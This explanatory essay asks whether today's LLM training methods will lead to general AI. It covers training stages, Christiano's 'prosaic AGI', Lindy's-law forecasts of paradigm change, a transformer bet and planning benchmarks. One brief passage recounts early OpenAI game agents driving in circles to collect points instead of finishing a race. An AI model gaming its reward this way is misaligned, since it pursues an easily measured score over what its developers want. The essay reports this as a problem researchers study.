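# Whether current training methods predict how future general AI will be built

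## What would it mean for today's training methods to predict general AI?

General AI, often called AGI (artificial general intelligence), is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Forecasts of when such a system will arrive, or what dangers it will bring, depend on assumptions about how developers will build it. Many forecasters expect developers to use something close to today's methods on a larger scale. Others expect general AI to need a method that nobody has found yet, in which case much of what researchers learn from present systems might not apply to it. Today's methods consist of several training procedures used in sequence, some of them only a couple of years old.

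A training method has four parts: an architecture, data, a loss function or reward, and an update rule. Fitting a straight line to a scatter of points is a simple example. The architecture is the formula for a line, and its parameters, the numbers that training can adjust, are the slope and intercept. The points are the data. The loss function measures how far the output is from what was wanted; for a line, this is usually the squared gap between the line and each point. The update rule finds parameters that make the loss small. *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* explains that a computer can calculate the best parameters for a line directly. Deep learning replaces the line with a large neural network, whose best parameters can't be calculated this way. Developers instead use gradient descent, which works out which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, moves all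 of them a small step, and repeats.

### How developers train a current model

The debate centres on large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained first to predict text. Leading companies disclose little about how they make them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 covers training in a few paragraphs. It says the model was trained on a mix of internet text, other datasets and machine-generated data, then underwent "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university in Abu Dhabi, has been far more open. Its report *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents a family of six models in detail, including the training logs. The largest ranks first or second on most coding and agent benchmarks when compared with four open models of the same period.

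That flagship is a transformer, the kind of network behind most LLMs. It reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each of its 61 layers, a mechanism called attention lets the model's representation of each token include information from the tokens before it. The network has about 375 billion parameters, but it uses only about 23 billion for each token. This is because most layers contain 192 blocks of parameters, called "experts", and activate only eight of them for any given token, plus one that is always active.

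Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The model starts with arbitrary parameters, receives text from web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, and predicts each next token. The loss is high when the model gave the true token a low probability. The flagship trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data were synthetic text, which other models had written or rewritten. According to the K2 Team, this stage gives the model most of its knowledge.

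The next stage is mid-training, which older accounts of LLMs leave out. The objective stays the same, but the data (1.9 trillion tokens here) are more carefully chosen and now include records of AI agents at work. The context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, grows in steps from 32,000 tokens to 512,000. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes mid-training as standard in frontier models and measures its effect. On one mid-sized model, 500 billion tokens of mid-training raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, from 60.7 to 64.5, with identical fine-tuning afterwards.

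The K2 Team then used reinforcement learning (RL), learning by trial and error from a reward. It trained five separate copies of the model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when it should. Each copy acted in an environment such as a code sandbox or a search engine, a verifier scored the result, and the update made successful behaviour more likely. When a program can check the result, as with code that must pass tests or a sum with a known answer, this is called RL with verifiable rewards. The team then merged the five copies by combining their parameters, which took minutes, and finished with imitation learning, in which the model learned to reproduce demonstrations chosen to fill its remaining gaps. The order can vary. The developers of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, used imitation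 learning before reinforcement learning, according to research notes on *Kimi K3*, and then distilled nine specialists into one model.

The K2 Team's outline of the flagship's training omits a well-known stage, training on human preferences. In this stage, people compare answers to the same request and pick the better one, and developers turn those choices into a reward that they use to train the model with reinforcement learning. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) traces the approach in language models to OpenAI's InstructGPT, and its public debut to ChatGPT in November 2022. Large companies still use it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the ingredients of post-training, and Anthropic's system card mentions crowd workers who do "preference selection". Some developers can therefore leave a stage out of their main sequence even though many people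 regard it as essential to today's training method.

When training ends, the developers freeze the model's parameters and put it to work, increasingly as an agent, and nothing it does on the job changes those parameters. A surrounding program, the harness, passes the model's commands to tools such as a terminal or a browser and feeds the results back as text. The agent remembers a job only through the text in its context window and any notes it has saved. Kimi (2026) warns that Kimi K3 can become highly unstable if the harness does not return the record of its earlier reasoning. With that record, the same model designed and verified a small chip in a single 48-hour run without supervision. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes engineering work that runs for days and a lead agent that coordinates more than a thousand others.

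### Christiano's "prosaic AGI"

In November 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the first clear statement of the idea that a sequence of this general sort might be enough. (Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue.) Christiano called the possibility "prosaic AGI", meaning general AI that people build without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. His bar for generality, a system that can replicate human behaviour, was a little different from the one above. "Prosaic" describes the ideas behind the system, not its abilities, and in the essay Christiano worries mostly about superhuman prosaic systems.

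Christiano made the modest claim that prosaic AGI had a more than 10% chance of happening, because no argument against it seemed convincing and because, over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well against approaches that require an understanding of how to think. Christiano expected developers to learn a good deal along the way, and did not claim that the architecture or optimiser of 2016 would survive. The transformer did not yet exist. Christiano guessed that reinforcement learning would train a superhuman system, because taking other frameworks past human level would need new ideas, and gave no special place to predicting text, so the essay did not predict today's sequence of training stages. The category "prosaic" is broad enough to cover everything that has happened since, which counts in its favour but also makes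 it hard to refute.

One reason to study a case that might have only a one-in-ten chance was that the work could begin immediately. Researchers could already write down code that might, with enough computation and tuning, produce a superhuman learner, but not code that would make such a learner pursue human values. Not knowing the details reduces the value of the work less than it seems to, and Christiano put a bound on the reduction. Suppose the possible designs differ so much that alignment work on one is useless for the others, and that the most likely design has probability *p*. A researcher who works on that design today does useful work with probability *p*, while one who knows the design in advance is certain to do useful work. Knowing the design therefore multiplies the value of an hour's work by at most 1/*p*, which is four if the most likely design has a one-in-four chance.

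Christiano also argued that general AI, whatever form it takes, will probably reuse many of the same techniques, so some of the work would carry over. He added that prosaic AGI is more likely if general AI comes soon, which is also when early research matters most. His rough guess was that an hour of work was ten times as valuable if AI arrived within fifteen years as if it came later. Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected that aligning a prosaic system was probably infeasible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem can't be solved, and that if this one can't be, people should want to find out early because they would have to rely on coordination to avoid a catastrophe.

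This argument is about where to put effort, and it holds nearly as well if the chance that current methods will lead to general AI is 10% as if it is 90%. It therefore gives only weak support to the claim that they *will*. The same caution applies to research that followed a similar plan. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, for example, reasons about misaligned goals by walking through an illustrative process for training AGI with deep learning. If general AI is built another way, the walk-through may still be instructive, but its conclusions will need a new argument.

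### Method, weaknesses and pace

"Current systems predict future ones" can mean that developers will reach general AI through roughly today's sequence of training methods, that today's weaknesses will persist, or that capabilities will keep improving at the recent rate. Any of these can be true while another is false, so it is a mistake to infer one from another. People often do this, most commonly when they conclude from "current models are bad at this" that "the method must be wrong".

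A weakness can disappear even when the training method stays the same. The K2 Team found that long training on extended tasks made its 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models prone to repetitive loops, so it added a short corrective stage for them. The team describes no such stage for its larger flagship model, which went through much the same training sequence. Someone who had seen only the small models might well have blamed the method for the looping, though size had a lot to do with it.

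A change of method can also fix one weakness while leaving another, such as the need for enormous amounts of data, in place. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, compares how people and machines learn to drive. Its writer got a licence in Florida after 50 supervised hours. LLMs have absorbed a vast amount of writing about cars but cannot drive one. Waymo's system, which learns from experience on the road and in simulation, can drive, but only after more than 200 million real miles and billions of virtual ones.

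Of the three, pace is the least tied to the others. The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) credits new attention mechanisms, a sparser use of experts and better data recipes with making training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for the previous generation, described in *Kimi K2* (2025). Such gains come from changing details of the method. A company that kept its method exactly the same would have slowed down unless it bought more computation. Larger changes can keep progress going when an older source of gains runs low. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* says that OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024 trained to reason at length before answering, changed what developers were scaling, because they could now let models think for longer as well as make them bigger.

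Models can also improve quickly on average while a particular weakness remains. RL with verifiable rewards accounts for much of the recent improvement in coding and reasoning, according to Transformer, but models still struggle in open-ended situations with no clear right answer to reward. A forecaster could therefore predict the overall trend correctly for years and still misjudge when models will overcome this weakness.

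### Which paradigm?

The question "will there be a new paradigm?" is also easy to misread, because a paradigm here is a family of training methods that share a basic learning principle, and some of these families contain others.

| Level | What its members share | Something outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Layers of simple units whose connection strengths come from training | Rules that experts write by hand |
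| Deep learning | Large networks trained by gradient descent | A network trained by simulated evolution |
| Transformers | Attention as the main way of relating tokens | A network that carries only a running summary of the text |
| LLMs | Pretraining on the prediction of text | A system that learns only from its own trial and error |
| LLMs with RL | Text prediction followed by reinforcement learning | A chatbot of 2020, with text prediction alone |

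The nesting is not perfectly neat, as the third row shows. In standard attention, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text grows. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports, from the released configuration of Kimi K3, that 69 of its 93 layers use linear attention and 24 use standard attention. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with three linear layers for every standard one, which handles a million tokens of context with about a quarter of the usual memory and computation. A strict reader could say that these models are no longer transformers, because three-quarters of the defining mechanism has gone. Most people would still call them transformers, or at least LLMs, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed the change.

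Several of the best-known critics of current methods reject one level but keep the level above it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that scaling LLMs will not produce human-level AI, and proposes systems that learn to predict the world in abstract form, largely from sights and sounds. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, wants systems that learn from experience without imitating human data. Both proposals still use neural networks, as Transformer points out. Even Yuan Cao, whose company is reviving symbolic reasoning, wants to combine it with a language model.

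Suppose general AI turns out to be a network with mostly linear attention, pretrained on video as much as on text, refined with reinforcement learning, and able to update its own parameters while in use. One person could call this the triumph of deep learning and another the end of the LLM paradigm, even if they had agreed in advance on every technical fact. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has given roughly even odds that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. His estimate fits either description, depending on how big the ideas prove to be.

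Conclusions about future AI can depend on different levels of today's methods. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, suggests that models pretrained on human writing pick up a rough version of human values from it, which makes them easier to steer than systems that learn from reward alone. This reassurance depends on the LLM level, so it would no longer apply if Silver's approach won, even though deep learning would still be in use. Christiano's 2016 worry that reinforcement learning optimises whatever reward is easy to calculate, rather than what people want, would still apply, and the problem might well get worse.

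## How often have AI's training methods changed, and what does that imply?

Leading AI developers have relied on large neural networks and gradient descent since about 2012. In that time they have replaced the dominant architecture once, after 2017, and added a major training stage every two or three years. The estimated rate of change, and any forecast based on it, therefore depends heavily on which changes the forecaster counts.

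### From hand-written rules to agents

Neural networks are older than most of the methods they replaced. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a simple network that adjusts the strength of its connections with experience, in the late 1950s. Transformer recounts that by 1971 most of the field had turned to writing rules by hand. Researchers asked doctors how they diagnosed bacterial infections and turned the answers into a program with hundreds of if-then rules. The program left out anything the doctors couldn't put into words. In the 1980s, researchers on larger projects tried to write down common sense the same way and found that a useful system needed far too many rules.

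Machine learning became the main approach to AI around the turn of the century. *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019) tracked the words in 25 years of abstracts and found that "logic" and "rule" gave way to "data" and "performance". Neural networks were still one of several machine learning methods. In 2012, a team at the University of Toronto entered a deep network, AlexNet, in a yearly contest to recognise objects in photographs and won by more than ten percentage points. Within a few years most of the field was training neural networks, usually a separate one for each task.

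Reinforcement learning became prominent next. DeepMind's DQN (2013) learned to play Atari games from screen pixels and the score. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first imitated human games and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaZero (2017) learned chess and Go from self-play alone, and beat Stockfish, the chess program that grandmasters trained against.

In the same year, researchers at Google published the transformer as a better way to translate. Sasha Rush, who was then working on translation software, told Chris Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that it was obviously useful straight away but that its importance for the rest of machine learning was hard to foresee. Older language networks read a text one word at a time, whereas a transformer can process all of a training text in parallel. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan,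 Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the computational foundation for today's LLMs. OpenAI increased the number of parameters from 1.5 billion in GPT-2 to 175 billion in GPT-3, which appeared in 2020 and could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt. In 2022, developers turned such models into chatbots by training them on human preferences. In 2024, they used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, and they have since extended it to agents that work with tools for hours or days.

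A laboratory that moved from hand-written rules to machine learning discarded the rules. Since 2020, however, developers have mostly added stages to their existing methods. They still used text prediction after introducing human-preference training and reasoning. Reinforcement learning also remained in use, although it went from being DeepMind's whole method to being a late stage in other developers' methods.

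### What could someone have predicted in 2016?

On December 5, 2016, OpenAI released Universe, a platform for training AI agents. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) describes how an agent would use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen's pixels and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. The aim was to train a single agent on any task a person can complete with a computer. Kaufman (2016), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Virtual World, Google Opens DeepMind Lab*, reports that Universe started with about 1,000 titles. DeepMind opened its own simulated world to the public the same week. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, told MIT Technology Review that the main product would be general-purpose learning algorithms, which developers could later apply to robotics and language. Jack Clark (2016), in his newsletter *Import AI*, concluded that AI's new "strategic battleground" was environments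 and computation rather than static datasets.

Suppose that a forecaster had taken these projects as a guide to 2026.

| Part of the method | Forecast from late 2016 | What happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic principle | Large neural networks and gradient descent | The same |
| Architecture | Convolutional networks for images, recurrent networks for text | Transformers, often mixed with newer recurrent layers |
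| Main source of knowledge | Experience in games and simulated worlds | Text, with experience in environments added later |
| Learning signal | Reward throughout | Prediction of text first, then reward |
| Use | One agent that can operate any program | Much the same, though agents often work through text commands |

The forecaster would have been right about the basic principle and the goal, but mostly wrong about how developers would get from one to the other. Sutskever expected algorithms from games to carry over to language. Instead, developers built language models first, and these could read instructions and write commands well enough to be trained into agents with reinforcement learning. For most of the following decade, static datasets of web text mattered more than environments. Environments became central again once models could learn from them, so Clark's prediction, which looked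 wrong in 2021, now looks rather good.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the work on Atari games "a misstep". The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, summarises the mistake as trying to get the full agent before the groundwork was there. This was harder to see at the time. Hao found that mentions of reinforcement learning were still rising steeply in late 2018, more than a year after the transformer paper, so even someone who had carefully counted papers would have picked the wrong method as the most promising.

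The errors would have affected some conclusions more than others. Transformer recounts that in OpenAI's early days, its researchers watched agents in a boat-racing game drive in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. Work on that problem, which already worried Christiano in 2016, is still useful because developers still train with rewards. Work that assumed an agent would start with no knowledge of people or language would have needed rethinking by 2020.

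Extrapolating from past changes in methods did no better. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said in Hao's article that AI had a different dominant technique in every decade: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks again in the 2010s. Domingos expected the 2020s to be no different, so the era of deep learning might soon end, but it has not ended with three years of the decade left. The pattern was also weaker than it looked, because symbolic approaches and knowledge-based systems both relied on explicit rules and another historian might have counted them as one period. Hao's papers go back only to 1993, so they can't confirm the first half of the list.

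A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten shared Domingos's doubts, and recalls dropping out of an AI PhD in 2016 because they thought deep learning was a fad. Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* (2019) reported similar doubts, but Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI responded that the data supported "continuing success" for deep learning, and he was right. Predicting that whatever already works will keep working has therefore done well for deep learning as a whole, but badly for the version of it that was most exciting in 2016.

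### Scott Alexander's forecast from Lindy's law

In May 2026, Scott Alexander used this history to make a forecast in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He addresses people who think that LLMs can't become general AI, so a new paradigm is needed and general AI must be far away. For the sake of argument, he accepts that a new paradigm is needed and asks how long it would take to arrive.

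The estimate uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for predicting how long something will last when only its age is known. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the default assumption that a process will continue for about as long as it already has. Its example is a geyser with a sign saying that it last erupted 100,000 years ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should not expect it to erupt that afternoon.

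The rule follows from one assumption, that the present is a random moment in the life of the paradigm. Call its age *a* and its total lifespan, which nobody knows, *L*. The fraction of its life that has passed is *a*/*L*, and if the present is a random moment, this fraction is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The paradigm will survive at least *t* more years if *L* is at least *a* + *t*, which means that the fraction is at most *a*/(*a* + *t*). The chance that a number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1 falls below some value is that value itself. So the probability of surviving *t* more years is

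*P*(survives *t* more years) = *a*/(*a* + *t*).

Setting this to one half gives *t* = *a*, the usual statement of the law. Setting it to three quarters gives *t* = *a*/3, which is the 25th percentile, the time by which there is a one-in-four chance that a replacement has arrived. Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so the 25th percentile is three years and the median is nine. The chance that they last another four years is 9/13, or 69%. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which makes it 16 years old and gives a 25th percentile of a little over five years.

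Under this distribution, transformers have a one-in-four chance of lasting another 27 years or more. Its tail is so long that the expected time until they are replaced is infinite, which means "about as long" has to refer to the median.

Alexander chose these two ages to match the views of two well-known sceptics. LeCun rejects LLMs but not deep learning, so on his view general AI needs a change as big as the transformer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which would be a change as big as deep learning. Alexander says that in either case the necessary paradigm has a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, about as long as people who believe in LLMs expect to wait for general AI. So even someone who is sure that LLMs will fail could have reason to worry about the early 2030s.

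### Which changes count?

The same essay lists the landmarks in the development of today's LLMs. Four of them fall in the past 16 years: modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), training on human feedback (2022) and reasoning at length before answering (2024). That is an average of one every four years. If landmarks arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in the next four years is *e*⁻¹, or about 37%.

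This figure is far from 69%, although both come from the same list. The difference between the formulas accounts for little of the gap. The table applies both formulas to changes of each size.

| Smallest change that counts | Most recent | No such change in 4 years, by Lindy's law | No such change in 4 years, by counting since 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any landmark on the list | 2024 | 33% | 37% (four in 16 years) |
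| As big as the transformer | 2017 | 69% | 61% (two in 16 years) |
| As big as deep learning | 2010 | 80% | 78% (one in 16 years) |

For a given definition of a change in training methods, the two approaches agree to within ten percentage points, but changing the definition moves the answer by more than forty points. The counts are also fragile, because starting the window at a major change makes such changes look more frequent than they are. If we exclude deep learning itself, there were three changes in 16 years, which implies a 47% chance of none in the next four.

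Which changes to count depends on what the forecast is for. A forecast of what AI systems will be able to do should count the additions of 2022 and 2024, since each made models far more useful while leaving the earlier training stages in place. A researcher whose work depends on models having learned from human writing can ignore both, and should ask how often developers have replaced human writing as the foundation of training. Some large engineering changes appear in nobody's count. For example, when Solar Open 2's developers switched to a mixture of linear and standard attention, the parameters they could reuse from their previous model made up only about 2.3% of the new one, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*.

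The estimate also depends on when the LLM paradigm began. Sutskever, quoted by Transformer, describes an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research since. If the paradigm began with large-scale pretraining in 2020, it was six years old in 2026, and its chance of surviving four more years falls from 69% to 60%. If it began with ChatGPT in late 2022, the chance is about 50%.

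Alexander's list also includes only methods that led to today's chatbots. It omits game-playing agents, though two leading laboratories devoted much of their effort to them for years. A list made in 2016 would have included them and might well have left out the work on translation that led to the transformer. Such lists tend to leave out smaller steps as those steps age, which could explain why the landmarks seem to come faster towards the end. The list shows a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 and modern deep learning only because it omits backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust each layer of a network. Backpropagation became popular in the 1980s, and developers still use it.

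### How far can the calculation be trusted?

Alexander recommends Lindy's law for "conditions of true ignorance", but forecasters know something about AI. The formula assumes that the present is a random moment in a paradigm's life. That assumption would fail if paradigms wear out, for example by using up the available data, and the formula would then overstate an old paradigm's chances of lasting. It would understate them if a paradigm becomes harder to replace as companies build chips and software for it and people build careers on it.

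We can test the law on past cases. In 2016, deep learning was six years old by Alexander's dating, so the law would have given it a 6/16 (38%) chance of surviving another ten years. Game-playing reinforcement learning, counted from DQN, was three years old and had a 23% chance of still being the leading approach ten years later. Deep learning survived, but game-playing reinforcement learning did not remain the leading approach. Early in 2019, when Domingos thought the era of deep learning might soon be over, the law would have given it about a 53% chance of lasting until now. These estimates are reasonable, and better than Domingos's guess, but three cases are too few to show that the law is well calibrated.

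Alexander is also forecasting an event that nobody can recognize when it happens. He counts from the invention of the transformer, which in 2017 was a better translation system. Its successor may already have been published in a paper that few people have read. Hao points out that many of the main techniques of the past 25 years date from around the 1950s and went in and out of fashion before they succeeded. A calculation that assumes no successor exists yet will tend to put its invention too late.

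However, an invention can take a long time to matter. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. Alexander answers that most of that time was spent scaling up, and that companies now have enough computing power to train a new kind of model at full size quickly. This is persuasive if computing power is the only thing missing, but some of the candidates need data that nobody has collected. *Transformer* reports that startups are paying people to film themselves doing laundry with cameras strapped to their heads.

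The next paradigm may also not be the one that general AI needs. Deep reinforcement learning was an advance in 2013, but it did not lead to general agents in the way its proponents expected. Hassabis considers it possible that two big ideas are missing. At the rate of two transformer-sized changes in 16 years, the chance of at least one in the next five years is 46%, but the chance of at least two is only 13%. Alexander's argument refutes the claim that a missing paradigm puts general AI safely far away, but it gives much weaker support to any particular date.

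#### Ideas and researchers

Alexander expects progress to be quicker than Lindy's law implies because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and AI systems may increasingly join the search. He therefore treats the law as an upper bound on the wait for the next paradigm. He acknowledges the objection that if the easy discoveries come first, the next paradigm should take longer to find than the last, but replies that fields also gain researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant.

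He offers no data for either side of this balance, and the history doesn't settle it. The gaps between landmarks shrink from seven years to five to two, as one would expect if growth in the field were the stronger effect, but the later landmarks are also smaller changes. The largest changes show no sign of coming faster. Seven years passed between modern deep learning and the transformer, and nine have passed since without anything that most people would consider comparable.

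What the new researchers work on also matters. Rush, in the conversation with Potts, explained why a growing field might search less widely. Training a very large model requires years of planning, which makes developers conservative about untested designs. Chip designers also build hardware that suits the transformer, which makes it work even better and makes alternatives harder to try. Alexander thinks that laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while scaling the old one still brings gains. If Rush and Alexander are right, thousands of extra researchers could speed up progress within the current paradigm but do little to bring forward the next one. Rush hoped that somebody with a modest university budget would find something radically different anyway.

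### The Frankle–Rush wager

Rush has a bet on this with Jonathan Frankle, whom he described in 2022 as a professor at Harvard. According to *Is attention all you need?*, a page on the play-money prediction market Manifold, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still holds the state of the art on most benchmarked natural language processing tasks on January 1, 2027. Otherwise, Rush wins.

Rush had a specific rival to the transformer in mind, S4. It is a state space model, and like linear attention, such models keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. Rush had also reviewed the transformer's first five years for a talk and concluded that nothing important in its core had changed, so code from 2017 was still close to what people used. The bet was on whether the next five years would be the same. In October 2022, Lindy's law would have given Frankle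 a 54% chance of winning. Rush was more pessimistic and told Potts, "I think I'm going to lose this bet."

With less than a month to go, that looks correct. In November 2025, 19 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave transformers a 98% chance of still leading at the start of 2027. The Manifold market was at only 64% in April 2026, but it uses play money, and several comments there are about what counts as a transformer. One trader asked about Jamba, a model in which layers descended from S4 greatly outnumber the attention layers. Another asked Rush about models with many "experts" and reported being told that such a model is a transformer if its experts are transformers.

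The best evidence on what developers have built comes from Tan and colleagues, who classified the attention designs of 58 publicly documented releases up to September 22, 2026. None of the six releases from 2022 and 2023 was a hybrid, which combines different ways of using earlier text. Hybrids made up 36% of the 25 releases from 2024 and 2025, and 63% of the 27 from 2026. The sample includes only selected releases, and some of the hybrids don't keep a running summary but only alternate between attention to nearby text and attention to all of it. Not every change has been toward hybrids. The Chinese company MiniMax went from a hybrid with linear attention back to full attention, and then to a design that looks up only selected parts of the text.

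Tan and colleagues also examined eleven of the highest-scoring open-weight models. In five of them, including Kimi K3, about three-quarters of the layers use linear attention. All eleven can still look up individual earlier tokens rather than relying only on a running summary. Closed models lead most benchmarks, but their developers don't publish such details, so outsiders can't check the best systems. Still, Frankle should win on any ordinary reading of "Transformer-like", though Rush was right to think something like S4 had a future.

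A stricter definition might not make the next bet of this kind easier to judge. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer?*, which stood at 44% in February 2026, counts a model if attention layers are the main way it relates tokens to one another, and explicitly includes linear attention. Kimi K3 would qualify. A model built mostly from Mamba-2 layers, which descend from S4, would be harder to classify because, as Tan and colleagues describe, the same calculation can be written either as a running summary or as a restricted form of attention.

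One Manifold trader sold a position against transformers because they had come to think that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on better ways to train with reinforcement learning. Much of the progress since 2022 has indeed come from new training stages, which don't affect who wins the bet.

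## Does poor planning show that neural networks are the wrong method?

Many people who expect a new method start from what current systems do badly, which a count of past changes leaves out. Their best-known argument is that neural networks plan badly and general AI must plan well, so developers will have to build general AI in some other way. Planning here means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal.

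Hardly anyone disputes that general AI must plan. Since GPT-3, researchers have used similar tasks to measure how well neural networks do it. But the conclusion that they are the wrong method also assumes that developers can't fix poor planning without replacing neural networks.

In *Deep neural networks can't make AGI*, a talk at a 2016 conference on AGI, Brandon Rohrer listed planning among the things that people do and deep networks don't. DeepMind's Atari player chose each action from what was on the screen at that moment. It easily beat people at games where this was enough, and did terribly at games that required a series of actions. Programs for Go and chess did plan, but Rohrer pointed out that the planning came from tree search, a conventional procedure that tries out possible moves and replies several steps ahead. He knew of no general solution to planning that used only deep neural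 networks. This was a fair account of the field in 2016, but it gave no reason why a network couldn't learn to try out sequences of actions for itself.

### What a planning test looks like

Early claims that LLMs could plan often rested on requests such as planning a wedding. Nobody carries out these plans, and readers tend to fill in the gaps. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) instead uses tasks from automated planning, a branch of AI with its own competitions and a formal language for describing problems.

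One of their examples has four blocks on a table. The red block is on the blue one, and the yellow block is on the orange one. The goal is to put the orange block on the red one. A state is the list of facts true at a given moment, such as "the hand is empty". The four actions are picking up a block from the table, putting it down there, stacking it on another block and unstacking it. Each action has preconditions, which must hold first, and effects, which change the state. Picking up a block requires an empty hand and a block on the table with nothing on top of it. Afterwards, the hand holds the block.

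The shortest plan has four steps: unstack yellow from orange, put yellow down, pick up orange, and stack orange on red. GPT-4's plan had six steps because it also moved the red block to the table unnecessarily, but it is still valid. A plan that started by picking up the orange block would fail immediately, since the yellow block is on top of it.

A simple program can check any plan. It starts from the initial state, confirms that each action's preconditions hold, applies the effects, and compares the last state with the goal. Finding a plan is much harder because the number of states grows quickly. Five blocks can be arranged into stacks in 501 ways, and ten blocks in almost 59 million. Classical planners are programs that search through such states, using rules of thumb to decide which to try first, and most of them learn nothing from data.

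### The case that LLMs can't plan

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues gave OpenAI's models 600 of these problems, each with three to five blocks. GPT-3 solved six and GPT-4 solved about 210. On 200 problems about moving packages by truck and aeroplane, GPT-4 solved at most 28. When the team gave 50 people one block problem each, 39 found a valid plan.

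The team then renamed everything. In one version, "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". In another, random strings of letters and digits replaced the names. The rules didn't change, so the same plans still worked, and the renamed problems would be no harder for a classical planner. GPT-4 solved one of the 600 problems with misleading words and none with random strings. The researchers concluded that it had succeeded earlier by matching familiar patterns rather than reasoning about the rules. The 50 people saw only the ordinary names, so the study doesn't show how much renaming would have hurt their performance. Still, a system that had worked out its plans from the rules would not have gone from solving 210 problems to solving none.

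Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that LLMs plan poorly because they retrieve something that resembles an answer instead of working one out. Their reason was that an LLM takes the same time to produce each token, however hard the question is. When it is asked for only a yes or no on whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms, it answers equally fast for every theorem, though some take enormously more work to settle than others. The researchers also found that models were no better at checking plans than at writing them, so a model couldn't improve by criticising its own work.

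One proposed remedy was to let the LLM suggest plans and have a separate program check them. The 2023 study had already tested this on 50 block problems that GPT-4 had failed. The checker reported the error in each failed plan, and GPT-4 tried again, up to 15 times. It solved 41 of the 50. On a version of the problems with misleading names, it solved only five of 50.

A footnote in the 2024 paper allows an exception for prompting a model to reason step by step, or training it on step-by-step data, because doing so changes the nature of the original prompt or training. A few months later, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1.

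*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a large reasoning model (LRM), within a week of its release. The model solved 587 of 600 block problems, compared with 376 for the best earlier model, Llama 3.1 405B. It solved 317 when the problems used misleading names, compared with five for Llama, and 224 when they used random strings. It solved only 24% of problems that needed at least 20 steps. It was also given 100 problems with impossible goals, and correctly called 27 of them impossible but wrote a full, useless plan for 54. Answering 100 questions cost $42, compared with at most $1.80 for the earlier models. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 block problems in about a quarter of a second each.

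### The 2025 and 2026 models

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and later added models from 2026. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. PlanBench's block problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while the new ones have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps. Each model received the formal description of a task and worked examples from two other domains. It had one attempt and no tools, and a standard program checked its plan. Three classical planners, two of them winners at the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes per task.

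| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |

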